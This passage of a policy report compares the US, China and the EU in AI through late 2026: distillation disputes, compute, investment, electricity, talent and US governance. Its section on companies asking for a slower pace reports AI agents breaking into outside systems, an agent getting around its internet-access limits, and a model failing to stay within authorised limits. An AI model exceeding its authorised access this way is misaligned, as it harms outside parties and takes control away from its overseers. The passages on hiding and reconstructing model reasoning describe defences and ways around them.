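Followers also save compute by learning which ideas work. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with little public information. The team's version scored 80.3% on an accuracy measure, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about half the compute. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies produced their own within months. DeepSeek's R1 may have used a tenth of o1's training compute, though Epoch AI describes its estimate of o1's compute as speculative.

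A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months for a new training run, during which the leader would keep improving. MiniMax and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, also use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't freed them from doing their own research.

Some inputs get cheaper with time. According to ChinaTalk, leading developers pay a premium for new datasets and reinforcement learning tasks, which sellers often offer to more customers months later at far lower prices. This is one reason ChinaTalk thinks following the leaders is worth more to China than the 6.5 months IFP attributes to distillation.

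Published research and open-weight models help both sides. American companies can read about DeepSeek's methods and download most leading Chinese models, while the strongest American models are closed. The American start-up Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Open weights probably help Chinese developers keep up with one another more than they help them catch up with the Americans. DeepSeek, for example, distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen models.

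Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. The AI Futures Project says companies hire their rivals' top researchers and question them about technical secrets. This makes a large lead in algorithms hard to keep, but it doesn't obviously favour China, because researchers move in both directions and American companies can pay more.

Scarcity has also pushed Chinese developers to use their chips more efficiently. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes how Moonshot and Alibaba store a model's parameters with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run. American companies do this too, though it is less central to their research. Epoch AI doubts that scarcity gives China an overall advantage in finding such methods, because testing new algorithms takes a lot of compute. Google and OpenAI, which have plenty of compute, developed the Transformer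 design behind modern language models, the scaling laws that relate compute to performance, and reasoning models.

China could shorten its lag further by concentrating its compute. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a single Chinese national project would use 10% of the world's compute, while the leading American company would have 15% to 20%. The American company would then have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute, which gives a lag of two to three months in the formula with G at 13. The concentration starts in 2026 in the scenario, but Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and others were still building competing models late that year, so it doesn't explain the present lag.

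### Accusations and denials

The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* dates the main accusations of distillation by Chinese companies to early 2026. OpenAI made its accusation on 12 February, Anthropic on 23 February and the White House on 23 April. Anthropic's February disclosure covered about 16 million exchanges, 13 million of which it attributed to MiniMax. In September, Anthropic claimed that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, and attributed over 151 million of them to Alibaba.

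The White House also accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand and on data illicitly obtained from American labs, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. China's embassy called the accusations "entirely unfounded", Live Trading News' *United States vs China* (2026) reports. Beijing threatened countermeasures if Washington used such claims to contain Chinese developers.

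Another Chinese response is to defend distillation. Fudan University (2026) calls it a widely accepted industry technique and objects to describing it as theft. Developers everywhere do use it, mostly to make smaller versions of their own models. But the American complaint is about collecting a competitor's outputs through fake accounts and against its terms of use, so common use of the technique doesn't settle the dispute.

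Outsiders can check only some of the evidence. Chinese models resemble American ones in measurable ways and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. This suggests that their training data included American models' outputs, but those outputs are all over the internet, so their presence doesn't prove a deliberate campaign to collect them. Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

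Account records would be better evidence, but they belong to companies that compete with the accused. The number of messages is also a poor measure of how much a Chinese company learned. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in China that resells access to Claude, and some resellers also sell their customers' conversations as training data. The same traffic can therefore include both ordinary use and material for distillation.

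The strongest evidence from the Chinese side that distillation helps comes from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not distil other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that Zhang thought distillation could keep closing the gap but would hardly ever let ByteDance take the lead. The Information reported a different motive, fear of the White House. Whichever motive is right, Zhang treated distillation as a viable and useful option, and acknowledged that giving it up was causing ByteDance to fall behind.

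None of this shows by how many months distillation shortens China's lag. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a steady lag of a few months fits a cycle of copying and release better than independent innovation. But a steady ratio between American and Chinese computing power would also produce a steady lag, and Epoch AI thinks that ratio explains why the gap has changed so little. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict access to models.

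### The defences of autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for attempts to extract it. They also moved to close a loophole, found in August, that had exposed this reasoning. Anthropic has started charging for some requests that Claude refuses, which makes failed distillation attempts expensive. It says the new measures have so far cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99% and might cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

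These are the companies' own figures. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. ChinaTalk points out that researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved greatly after training on the reconstructions.

Hiding the reasoning also protects some skills better than others. When the answer to a mathematics problem is a single number, most of the useful information is in the reasoning. But a model that writes software for a customer has to show its code and many of its actions. A copier can train on these, test which code works, and continue with its own reinforcement learning. Coding is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

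Tom's Hardware cites a report from The Information that hidden reasoning is already causing problems for DeepSeek. Zhipu's reported delays are weaker evidence of such problems, because Reuters attributed them to a chip shortage. New limits on renting chips took effect the same autumn, so a longer lag would not show which policy caused it.

December was also too early to see the full effect. Even if all Chinese progress had stopped at the beginning of September, the backward-looking lag would have grown by only three months. Chinese companies can also keep using data they have already collected.

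### Will followers keep up?

Späth observes that open-weight models keep catching up within months. One expectation based on this is that China's lag will stay roughly constant, because every American advance also gives Chinese developers something better to learn from. Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier behind an American speedboat, who can sometimes go faster than the boat but can't overtake it, and who slows down when the boat does.

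The other expectation is that the lead will grow because AI will speed up AI research. A developer with more chips can run more AI researchers and test more of their ideas. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the gap in capability even if the compute ratio stays the same. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes a scenario in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and pulling away, provided that Washington tightens chip controls and stops distillation. In its other scenario, Chinese models stay only a few months behind. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it would benefit commercially from the restrictions it recommends.

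The AI Futures Project also argues that compute is important. In its model, a thousandfold increase in research talent speeds up progress only 25-fold, because researchers have to wait for chips to test their ideas. A Chinese advantage in talent would therefore help China little. But in the group's scenario, China is only three to six months behind through 2028, partly because the group assumes that China concentrates its compute and steals American secrets. The group expects a strong and lasting American lead only if the United States enforces chip controls much better.

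Both expectations could be partly right, because the gap in capability can grow while the lag in months stays constant. Suppose China is seven months behind when American AI systems double the speed of American research. Over the next seven months, the United States makes progress that would previously have taken 14 months. If China then reaches the same point and doubles its own speed, it remains seven months behind, but that lag now represents twice as much progress. If a shortage of chips limited China's speed-up to 1.5-fold, the lag itself would also grow, by three months a year.

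Such a speed-up isn't certain. Fist, Khan and colleagues find evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, but say it is less clear how much this would accelerate AI capabilities. Followers may also automate their research. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) notes MiniMax's claim that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training, and warns that distilled American models could help China at this critical stage.

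Trend lines by scaling01 project that a Chinese model will match Claude Mythos Preview between about January and June 2027. A match by then would support the view that followers keep up. If no Chinese model has matched it by late summer, that would be evidence of a growing lead, especially if the gap in ECI points has also widened.

The pattern of any slowdown would help identify its cause. If Chinese models fell behind in mathematics but kept up in coding, hidden reasoning would be a likely cause. If companies that relied on rented chips fell behind first, the export rules would be a more likely one. If automated research were responsible, the American companies with the most compute should also pull away from smaller American ones, which are less affected by hidden reasoning and export rules.

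## How do money, electricity and skilled people compare?

Chips still limit China more than money, electricity or people do. American developers have the most money, but they may run short of electricity and building sites. EU companies can buy chips that Chinese companies can't, but they spend far less on chips than American or Chinese companies do.

### What the largest companies spend

Goldman Sachs expects five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) to make capital investments of over $750 billion in 2026, and four Chinese companies (Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent) to invest about $100 billion, according to Wallstreetcn's *AI大战* (2026). The ratio of 7.5 to 1 is close to the sevenfold American advantage in compute. The research firm TrendForce forecast a similar total of $830 billion for the same nine companies, according to Evertiq's *AI boom pushes hyperscaler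 CapEx towards USD 830 billion in 2026* (2026). TrendForce describes the nine as the world's top cloud providers, and none of them is European.

The Chinese total is less certain than the American one. According to TrendForce, ByteDance hasn't published a detailed plan for 2026. Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026* gives ByteDance's target as about $23 billion and Alibaba's commitment as $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Tencent and Baidu would together have to invest almost $60 billion to reach Goldman's total, but Tencent's quarterly spending fell in late 2025. Alibaba has said a larger plan is coming, which could fill part of the gap.

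Goldman also says that company spending understates China's effort, because data centres cost much less to build there and the government leads much of the investment. The government plans to put 2 trillion yuan, about $280 billion, into a national computing network between 2026 and 2030. Spread evenly, that would add $56 billion a year and bring the Chinese total to about a fifth of the American one. Some of this money may pay for ordinary computing or overlap with what the companies spend.

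Low wages make Chinese budgets go further. AI engineers in China earn about $57,000 a year, according to Fortune (2026). But ByteDance has set aside more than half of its 2026 budget for AI chips, and low wages don't reduce the price of chips. If everything except chips cost half as much in China, $100 billion there would buy about as much as $140 billion in the United States.

American companies also spend a lot outside the United States, so Goldman Sachs (2026) calculated AI investment by location. It subtracted what the hyperscalers (the companies with the largest cloud data centres) were already investing in 2022, and added investment by private and foreign companies. The result was $581 billion in the United States and about $1 trillion worldwide. According to Financial Express' *Goldman Sachs pegs global AI investment at $1 trillion in 2026* (2026), the usual American figure, by then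 $794 billion, overstates investment inside the country by roughly $200 billion.

About 9% of the American hyperscalers' spending goes to Europe, 卜 reports in *8000亿资本开支不是顶？* (2026). That share would be about $70 billion in 2026. Mistral's 35,000 H100-equivalents near Paris would cost only about $0.6 billion at the server prices in the Supermicro smuggling case. American companies will own most of the new data-centre capacity in Europe and choose its customers.

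### Private investors and the Chinese state

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round exceeded the combined total for China and Europe.

The report gives $20.9 billion for Europe but no figure for the EU. Subtracting the United Kingdom's $5.9 billion leaves $15 billion, which may include other countries outside the EU. The four EU members that the report lists separately (France, Germany, Belgium and Sweden) received $10.4 billion. The EU total is therefore between about $10 billion and $15 billion, similar to China's.

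That similarity is misleading, because the figures cover only deals such as venture capital rounds. They leave out what companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance spend on their own AI work, and money from Chinese government guidance funds, which invest for profit and to advance state priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Even if they had invested all of it in the last ten of those years, that would be about $18 billion a year. Adding that to China's private investment in 2025 would still leave the American total nine times as large.

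Public money makes less difference in the United States and Europe than in China. Stanford HAI reports that the US government awarded about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024. That is less than a tenth of American private investment in AI in 2025 alone. European governments committed about $3.7 billion in AI contracts over the same period, $1.6 billion of it from the United Kingdom.

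Chinese start-ups feel the shortage of capital most. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that they lack both capital and compute. An industry figure quoted in The Star's *Chinese AI app startups lag behind US peers in making money* (2025) also said that raising funds was harder in China than in the United States. Alibaba and ByteDance have much more money, so a lack of chips is more likely to hold them back.

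### Who earns money from AI?

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue grew from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI (2026). In October, Epoch AI estimated that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as those two companies. The difference between the countries is larger than this, because the American figure leaves out Google, Microsoft and Meta.

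OpenAI has to give Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030, and Anthropic shares revenue with Amazon and Google, but that money stays with American companies. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together lose more than $30 billion a year. They therefore still depend on investors.

In Stanford HAI's comparison of AI companies, which used data up to early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annual revenue of about $44 billion, Mistral had about $400 million, and China's Z.ai had $53 million. Mistral earned more than seven times as much as Z.ai, although Z.ai builds stronger models. Revenue helps a company pay for its next model but is a poor guide to how good that model will be.

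Revenue also understates how much people use Chinese models. DeepSeek charges $0.14 per million input tokens for its V4 Flash model, while OpenAI charges $5 for GPT-5.5. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, the American share of tokens fell from about 70% to 30% in a year, according to The Brussels Times (2026). If China aims to spread its models, it can make progress with little revenue, but it then needs other funding to train the next ones.

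### Could the United States run out of money?

The hyperscalers now invest more than their businesses bring in, so they have to borrow or sell shares. Al Bayan's *1.2 تريليون دولار إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي في 2027* (2026) reports that Goldman expects growth in the hyperscalers' capital spending to slow from about 100% in 2026 to 54% in 2027 and 12% in 2028. Goldman's strategists estimate that users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications for the hyperscalers to earn strong returns. That is almost ten times what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in August.

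Lenders aren't very worried yet. The hyperscalers have issued more than $350 billion of bonds this year, according to The Brussels Times. Borrowers pay about 1.15 percentage points more than a safe benchmark on AI-related debt, while similarly rated companies pay 0.78 points more. On $350 billion, the difference costs the hyperscalers about $1.3 billion a year, which is tiny compared with their capital spending. But if lenders lost confidence, much of the American advantage in new chips could disappear within a year or two, because so much of the world's compute is new.

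### Electricity and places to build

According to an opinion piece in The Brussels Times, China is adding generating capacity much faster than the United States, and its advantage is likely to come increasingly from being able to connect data centres without a political fight. About two-thirds of people in the United States oppose building data centres, according to a New York Times/Siena poll cited in the piece. Local opposition there blocked or delayed some 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

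That sum equals about a sixth of the hyperscalers' spending for the whole year, but it overstates the loss. Developers may build a delayed project later or move a blocked one elsewhere, and they would have spread the cost over several years.

Grid operators are also struggling to handle the number of connection requests, and makers of electrical equipment have backlogs of several years. Because of these delays, companies are planning data centres with their own power supply and no grid connection. Such sites were rare a year ago but could make up a third of future capacity, according to a Goldman report described in The Tribune's *AI infrastructure struggling to keep pace with surging demand* (2026). They avoid the wait for a connection but may still face equipment shortages and local opposition.

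China seems to have room for more chips than it can get. Goldman Sachs' *China’s AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (2025) reports that Chinese data centres had 60% as much capacity as American ones in mid-2025, but China has only about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States. Much of China's data-centre capacity serves ordinary computing, so the country couldn't simply fill it with AI chips. The report also forecast that electricity demand from Chinese data centres would grow only 25% in 2025, while the power capacity of AI data centres worldwide is more than doubling each year.

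Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. But Goldman puts China's capacity at 60% of the American level, so either Chinese sites are much larger or the count misses many of them.

### Why cheap electricity can't replace chips

Stanford HAI estimates the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 GW, comparable to New York State's peak demand. That is about 1.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, or 15,000 kilowatt-hours in a year of constant use. At an illustrative price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each H100-equivalent would cost about $1,500 a year.

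Halving the price of electricity would cut the annual cost of powering a chip from $1,500 to $750. But a Chinese company that buys a smuggled chip for 1.5 to 2 times its original price of about $18,000 pays an extra $9,000 to $18,000. Recovering that through half-price electricity would take 12 to 24 years, and the chip would be obsolete long before then.

China also uses about 2.2 times as much electricity per H100-equivalent as the world average, based on Europe 2031's two estimates of China's share of compute. That would more than cancel out the savings from paying half as much for electricity.

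In the United States, getting electricity quickly matters more than getting it cheaply. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX about $920 million a month for access to roughly 110,000 Nvidia chips. A finished data centre of that size would lose about that much rent for every month it waited for a connection, so its owner could afford to pay far more than the usual price to get electricity sooner.

Electricity would give China a real advantage only if a severe shortage left American chips idle while China could power all of its own. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, leaving 10% of American chips without power would shorten China's predicted lag by only about half a month, and leaving half of them without power would shorten it by just over three months.

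China would also need many more chips to benefit from building power plants faster. The chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026 would need only about 3 GW, even at 2.2 times the average consumption. Cheap electricity could matter much more in the 2030s if Chinese chipmakers overcome their current limits, or sooner if China let in large numbers of American chips and the United States kept allowing their sale.

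Europe's electricity needs for AI are modest so far, but Europe 2031's forecast implies adding almost 4 GW of AI data centres a year until 2031. High electricity prices could still drive projects away. If a European site paid 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, running a server for four years would cost about as much in electricity as the server itself. European companies could avoid these prices by training their models elsewhere, but their governments would then have less control over the chips.

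### Where the best researchers work

Researchers from China made up nearly a third of the world's top AI talent in a 2020 study by the Paulson Institute, an American organisation that promotes ties with China. Most of them worked for American companies and universities, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). The study identified top researchers by their papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so it leaves out engineers who build models but don't publish.

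Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked 100 of the Chinese researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019. Low (2025) reports that 87 of them were still doing research at American universities or companies in late 2025. At most 13 had returned to China, since some may have moved to other countries or stopped doing research. An earlier study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that nine out of ten Chinese nationals who earned AI doctorates in the United States through 2018 stayed for at least five years.

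The American share of elite researchers fell from almost three-fifths in 2019 to two-fifths in 2022, according to MIT Technology Review (2024). This can happen even if established researchers stay in the United States, as long as more of the new ones start their careers in China. China produces 1.5 to 2 times as many AI-related PhDs as the United States, according to Fortune. Its talent pool can therefore grow quickly even if few Chinese researchers return from abroad.

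A much broader dataset shows that far fewer AI researchers and developers now move to the United States than in 2017. According to Stanford HAI, arrivals are down 89% over that period and fell by 80% in the last year. The data come from the company Zeki, which identifies people by research papers, new models and other published work. Zeki covers only talent outside China, so the figures don't show whether fewer Chinese researchers are coming.

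The United States still gains more people than it loses. Its net gain averaged 26 people a month in 2025, down from a peak of 325 in 2022. That is about 300 a year in a country where Zeki counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors. At the 2022 rate, the gain would have been about 3,900 a year, or almost 2% of that total. So the United States is losing a source of growth, but most of its existing researchers are staying.

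### Is Europe losing its researchers?

The eight EU countries in Zeki's published figures have about 120,500 AI authors and inventors, more than half as many as the United States. Germany has the most, with 48,520. In 2025 the eight countries had a combined net loss of only about 14 people, because net gains in Spain and Denmark offset most of the losses in Germany, the Netherlands and elsewhere.

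These figures don't rule out a damaging loss of talent. Zeki counts everyone equally, but only a few people know how to train a frontier model, and losing ten of them could matter more than gaining a hundred others. Someone who joins an American company's office in Paris also doesn't count as leaving. Späth could therefore be right that many European-trained researchers end up working for American firms, even if few of them emigrate now.

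The EU's researchers do not work as one team either. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) compared the number of joint papers between countries with the number expected by chance. Between 2017 and 2021, Germany, France and Italy had strong ties to smaller European neighbours but not to one another.

The EU has enough trained people to staff several large developers, but top researchers tend to go where they can do the most advanced work, which requires chips and money. Adding up separate scores for each actor's money, compute and talent would therefore count part of the same advantage more than once.

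### The inputs side by side

| Input | United States | China | EU | Date and quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by large companies | Over $750 billion (five companies) | About $100 billion (four companies) | No company among the nine largest | 2026 forecasts. Good for the US, fair for China |
| Private investment in AI companies | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | $10–15 billion | 2025. Good for the US, too low for China. EU range calculated from national figures |
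| Government money for AI | $20.4 billion in contracts and grants, 2013–2024 | $184 billion from guidance funds, 2000–2023 | About $2 billion in contracts, 2013–2024 (Europe without the UK) | Poor, because definitions and periods differ |
| Annual AI revenue | $105 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic) | About 10% of that (six companies) | $400 million (Mistral) | August 2026, October 2026 and about early 2026. Fair, but leaves out large American companies |
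| Capacity of all data centres | Highest of the three | 60% of the US level | No figure | Mid-2025. Fair, but includes ordinary computing |
| Electricity and siting | 75 projects blocked or delayed in one quarter | Adding generating capacity much faster than the US | About 2 GW of AI data centres in all of Europe | 2026. Poor. The US and Chinese entries come from an opinion article |
| AI authors and inventors | 220,520 | Not covered | About 120,500 in eight countries | 2025. Fair, but a very broad definition of talent |
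| Net migration of AI authors and inventors | About 300 gained | Not covered | About 14 lost in eight countries | 2025. Fair for numbers, poor for the loss of top researchers |
| Share of elite researchers working there | About 40% | Lower than the US, but rising | No figure | 2022. Out of date |
| Input most likely to limit it | Electricity and sites, later perhaps financing | Chips, and capital for start-ups | Money for large AI projects | Late 2026. A judgement based on the figures above |

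## What does the United States want from AI, and how does it govern it?

The Trump administration wants to keep the United States ahead of every other country in AI and has refused to slow development for safety. It governs frontier developers mainly through voluntary agreements, though several states have passed binding laws. Some of these developers asked for a slower pace in 2026. In November of that year, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress.

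### The official aims

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, is the administration's main statement of its aims. It says the country is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and that victory will bring prosperity, competitiveness and national security. The White House's *AI Action Plan* page adds that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. This describes a contest for market share as much as for the best model, and second place in a contest for market share would still have some value. Trump's foreword to the plan, quoted by Computer Weekly, leaves less room for second place, calling "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative.

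Trump has since used the American lead as a reason not to regulate. On 21 May 2026 he called off the signing of an order on AI testing because he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", as binarybreakaway reported in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). After a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he put the lead at a year or more, perhaps a year and a half.

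That is more than most measurements support, although it overlaps with the forward-looking lag of seven to 14 months. He also said that a country in the lead doesn't open its technology to others. If he means it, the United States would reject the kind of knowledge-sharing deal that Stafford and Trager modelled.

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then rejected any "globalist regulation" of it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026).

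### Military and commercial motives

The United States openly wants military advantage from AI. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. According to the White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the memorandum aims for "technological overmatch against every adversary" and orders agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers. A month earlier, the Department of War had announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks.

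The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that nobody, including a supplier, can disable or change an AI system without prior approval if American forces depend on it. This directive, which follows the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, would limit a company's power to withdraw a model it considers unsafe. It doesn't prevent a company from pausing the training of its next model.

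Companies and their investors have bet a great deal of money on fast progress. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked stock market prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Much of this value depends on models that don't exist yet, so a long pause would be expensive for these companies even if no competitor overtook them.

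Anthropic's prospectus also warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list every serious risk in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a more costly step by delaying his company's listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

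The government also hopes for economic growth, but the available estimates are poor. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, claims that replacing state AI laws with a national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that rests on the CCIA's own assumptions.

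### Federal testing without a federal law

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, as Keith noted on 2 December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The main federal rules on frontier models come from Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, 12 days after he called off the first signing.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, creates a voluntary testing system. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this system to create a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

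An earlier draft proposed 90 days. Craig McDonogh, a consultant cited by PPC Land, says Trump delayed signing after industry pushback, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the White House on AI. Even 90 days would not necessarily have shortened American companies' lead by three months, because they could have kept training the next model while the government tested the previous one.

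Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final order, according to Fortune (2026). It changed little for Anthropic, which was already limiting Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. The order is also narrow, since a model that was poor at hacking but able to help with biological weapons or deceive its developers might never be covered.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has also opened an inquiry into the industry. Reuters reported on 30 September that an FTC official had confirmed the inquiry covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Unlike the testing order, an FTC inquiry can lead to penalties, but only for breaches of existing law.

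### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of control:

- **Controls inside the company.** Developers monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They also make sure that the models do not hack into other systems.
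- **An internal oversight team.** Its staff check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** Someone from outside the company makes the same checks.
- **An independent board committee.** Its members receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and oversee the repairs.

The accord covers more dangers than the June order, including biological and chemical threats. But it has no legal force, and Trump called it only "morally binding". Each company chooses its own auditor, and the companies do not all have to pass a common test. The accord also does not require a company to stop if an auditor finds a serious problem. Basu reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

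The administration has since added some supervision. According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), Trump's new AI task force told developers in October to report incidents. On 3 December its members met the companies and agreed on deadlines, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for its controls, and its board committee should have met to review compliance. If a company misses these dates without consequences, that will be good evidence that the accord doesn't restrain anyone.

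### State laws and attempts to override them

Developers face more binding duties from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Illinois also has binding AI rules, including limits on discriminatory uses of AI by employers. None of these states limits how fast a company may improve its models. Their laws make it easier to find out what a company is doing. In the models of AI races, this raises the chance of catching careless developers.

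The industry and the administration have tried several ways to override such laws:

| Date | Attempt | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI laws in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to sue states and cut some broadband funds for those with "onerous" AI laws | Colorado rewrote its AI law before any court ruled on it |
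| March 2026 | White House proposal for a "minimally burdensome" national standard | Congress has not passed it |
| July 2026 | FTC proposal to declare that federal rules override conflicting state laws | The FTC asked for comments |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a bill from both parties to stop states from adding certain duties for frontier developers | Its Democratic co-author is rewriting it |

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the weaker replacement in May, after xAI and the Justice Department sued over the original law. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version removed important testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Federal pressure can therefore affect state law without a new federal statute, although it didn't stop Connecticut from passing a broad AI law the same month.

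The FRONTIER Act covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Its original version would have barred states from adding requirements on risk disclosure, independent audits or incident reports. On 19 November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed instead a federal minimum that would leave stricter state laws in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would also require audits and disclosures when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes.

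Support for state powers crosses party lines. Three days after Trahan's proposal, the National Governors Association asked Congress to let the federal government handle national and international risks while states govern the uses of AI they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would require companies to publish safety protocols and protect employees who report problems.

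### The companies that asked for a slower pace

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several American developers broke into outside computer systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their cyber skills. According to Basu, The New York Times later reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before such attacks began.

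On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed three steps. Developers would let independent evaluators work inside their companies, the industry would coordinate how fast it advanced, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its competitors did. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed with the need to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators too, and that Elon Musk, who controls xAI, wrote "Dario is right". But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that companies could manage without an industry-wide slowdown, according to ETV Bharat, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own over safety concerns.

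OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some of their work. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

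These pauses show that American developers will accept some delay without a law or a promise from China. But two weeks is only about 7% of a seven-month lead, and each pause was a response to a particular failure. They are little evidence of whether a company would stop for six months because of a danger that had not yet caused an incident, or with a Chinese rival only weeks behind. The essay's second step is the hardest because a company that slows down alone would fall behind its American rivals long before it fell behind Chinese ones.

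Trump answered that AI needed no guardrail except a "STRONG AND SMART" president, Axios reported on 14 September. He made his remark about brakes 12 days later, and the accord followed three days after that. The accord includes external evaluators, which resemble Amodei's first step, but does not limit the pace of development.

### What voters objected to

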